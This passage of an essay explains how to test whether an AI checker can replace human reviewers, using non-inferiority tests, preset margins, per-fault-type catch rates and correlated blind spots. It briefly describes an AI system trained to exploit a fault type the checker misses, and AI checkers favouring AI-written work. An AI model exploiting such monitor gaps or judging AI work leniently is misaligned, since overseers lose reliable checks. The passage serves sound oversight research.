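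Adding an AI check to an existing process needs much less evidence than replacing the human reviewers. If the AI misses a fault, the reviewers may still catch it, so the main risks are that they waste time on false alarms or become less careful because they trust the AI.

The oversight process often involves more than one person. The 82 scientific papers had about three human reviewers each, and an editor would read all their reviews together. The study's main comparison was between an AI reviewer and the best single human reviewer. A journal that replaced its reviewers with one AI model would lose the combined criticisms of all three, which rarely overlapped.

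People and AI together may also do better than either does alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which people working with AI assessed the quality of medical evidence with 89 to 96 percent accuracy, better than people or AI alone. In OpenAI's CriticGPT experiments, contractors who used the program caught about as many bugs as the program did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. But Kulveit and colleagues cite other research in which adding an AI teammate often reduced communication and trust, so a company has to test its own combination of people and AI.

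Anthropic has already used a baseline of this kind. It pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards that are supposed to stop people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons. In February 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal of building an internal method, probably a largely automated one, that would match what its hundreds of paid participants could find together. It reported in October that it had succeeded. Anthropic chose a strong baseline in advance, but it judged the result itself, and the goal didn't specify a numerical margin.

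### How a non-inferiority test works

Suppose a company plants one fault in each of several hundred programs and gives 200 to an AI checker, 200 to lay checkers and 200 to an expert team. These numbers are invented.

| Human baseline | Faults people catch | Faults the AI catches | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay checkers | 60% | 78% | +18 | +9 to +27 |
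| Expert team | 85% | 78% | −7 | −15 to +1 |

The interval depends on the standard error, which measures how much the lead would vary by chance if the company repeated the test. With a for the AI's catch rate and b for the people's,

standard error = √( a(1 − a)/200 + b(1 − b)/200 )

The standard error of the AI's lead over the experts is √(0.78 × 0.22/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.039, or 3.9 points. The interval is the lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −15 to +1 points.

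The AI beats the lay checkers by 18 points, so a company could truthfully announce that its AI outperforms people. Judging the AI by that comparison alone would be like judging Democratic AI only by its win over 61 referees with an hour of training.

The comparison with the experts is easier to misread. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant on an ordinary statistical test, but the result is consistent with the AI catching 15 fewer faults per 100.

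A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the AI is worse by more than an acceptable margin, and the AI passes only if the data rule this out. If the margin is 5 points, the whole interval must be above −5. Here it goes down to −15, so the AI fails the test.

The AI would have failed even if it had caught 85 percent of the faults, the same share as the experts, because with 200 cases per side the interval would have run from −7 to +7 percentage points. An AI that is truly equal to the experts needs about 800 cases per side to have an 80 percent chance of passing. The test therefore gives companies a reason to run large studies, whereas the ordinary test gives them a reason to run small ones, which are more likely to find "no significant difference".

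The company has to choose the margin before it sees the results, or it could look at an interval that ends at −15 and decide that 16 points is acceptable. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues has a similar rule for tests of dangerous abilities, under which companies should report what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance.

The same margin can allow very different increases in missed faults, depending on how many faults the experts catch. If experts catch 85 percent, a 5-point margin lets the AI miss 20 percent instead of 15, a third more. If they catch 98 percent, it lets the AI miss 7 percent instead of 2, three and a half times as many. For serious faults, it makes more sense to limit the relative increase in missed faults, for example to 10 percent.

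Small losses can also add up. Suppose the company replaces its experts with an AI that is 5 points worse, then replaces that AI twice, each time with a model that is another 5 points worse. Every replacement is within the margin, but the catch rate has fallen from 85 to 70 percent. Each new model should therefore be compared with the original expert baseline, not just with the model before it.

### Worst cases and shared blind spots

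An AI checker could pass a test of its average performance and still miss one type of fault every time. Suppose there are ten equally common types, and the AI catches 87 percent of nine types and none of the tenth. Its average is 78 percent, as in the example above. If developers then train another AI system to pass this checker, the training will favour the tenth type, because the checker doesn't penalise those faults. The checker's catch rate could fall a long way without any change to the checker itself, much as KataGo lost to an amateur who knew its weakness.

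To look for such gaps, the company could pay skilled people to spend a fixed time using AI tools to create faults that the checker misses. It should also have them try to create faults that the experts miss, since people have blind spots too. The company should report the catch rate for each type of fault and include enough cases of each serious type to measure its rate separately.

Adding a second AI checker might not help much. If each of two checkers misses a share m of the faults, then

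share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between the checkers' mistakes, from 0 if the mistakes are unrelated to 1 if the checkers always miss the same faults. The AI in the example misses 22 percent of faults, and a lay checker misses 40 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss 0.22 × 0.40 = 8.8 percent.

| Who checks each case | Faults that nobody catches |
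|---|---|
| One AI | 22% |
| Two AIs with unrelated mistakes | 4.8% |
| Two AIs with a correlation of 0.5 | 13.4% |
| One AI and one lay checker with unrelated mistakes | 8.8% |

With a correlation of 0.5, a second AI is less useful than a lay checker, even though the lay checker performs much worse alone. A test that scores each checker separately would not reveal this, so the company might dismiss the people who were contributing the most.

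Some evidence suggests that AI checkers make similar criticisms. In the study of scientific papers, two AI reviewers overlapped on 21 percent of their criticisms, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers, even though the models came from three different companies. This overlap doesn't prove that AI reviewers miss the same faults, but it makes that more likely. AI checkers may also judge AI work too favorably, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

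But human reviewers also miss things. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. This is a good reason to add AI to a human panel, and a reason to doubt that people alone are the safest choice.

### Can companies afford expert baselines?

AI checks are cheap, so the AI can check more cases to reduce the number the expert team needs to check below 800. If the AI checks 4,000 cases, about 450 expert cases give the same 80 percent chance of passing. At one hour of expert time per case and the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, the expert baseline would cost about $67,500, roughly twice the most that their 28 researchers could have earned in the study.

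To reuse this baseline for later models, the company has to keep the planted faults secret and make sure they still resemble the ones in real work. If new models produce new kinds of faults, it will need new cases. Creating 4,000 realistic faults may also cost more than the experts do.

For some work, such as checking a research project that takes months, having experts check even 100 cases before the handover may be impractical. A company can still let AI do most of the checking while experts check a random sample. Ten cases a week would give it 450 in under a year. The sample also keeps experts in practice, and it can reveal a decline in the AI's performance that a single test before the handover would miss. If the company can't afford even the sample, it doesn't know whether the AI is as good as the experts, and the cost of testing is not a reason to assume it is.

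### What if human oversight is already poor?

A stronger objection is that real human checkers often fall far short of the expert team in the example. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees judge the same sample of that year's submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, all three AI models outscored the lowest-rated human reviewer on every measure. Requiring AI to match an ideal team could leave a bad process in place for years.

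This objection is right that waiting lets more faults through. If a company's real checkers are rushed and catch 60 percent of faults, an AI that catches 78 percent would find 18 more in every 100, and the company should start using it immediately. But it can do so without dismissing anyone, and the checkers and the AI together would catch as many as 91 percent if their mistakes are unrelated. Once the AI is available, the realistic alternative to replacing the checkers is to have them work with it, so the AI alone has to match what they achieve together.

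The company also controls its current oversight process, so if the AI only had to beat that process, the company could qualify it by giving human checkers less time per case. Comparing the AI with an expert team that has enough time shows how much of the AI's lead comes from its own skill and how much comes from the company's neglect of its human checkers.

Matching the current process may not be enough when a missed fault could cause a disaster. In those cases, the company also needs a minimum catch rate that doesn't depend on how well anyone does now. If neither the AI nor the experts can reach that minimum, the company shouldn't use the system they are checking until one of them can.
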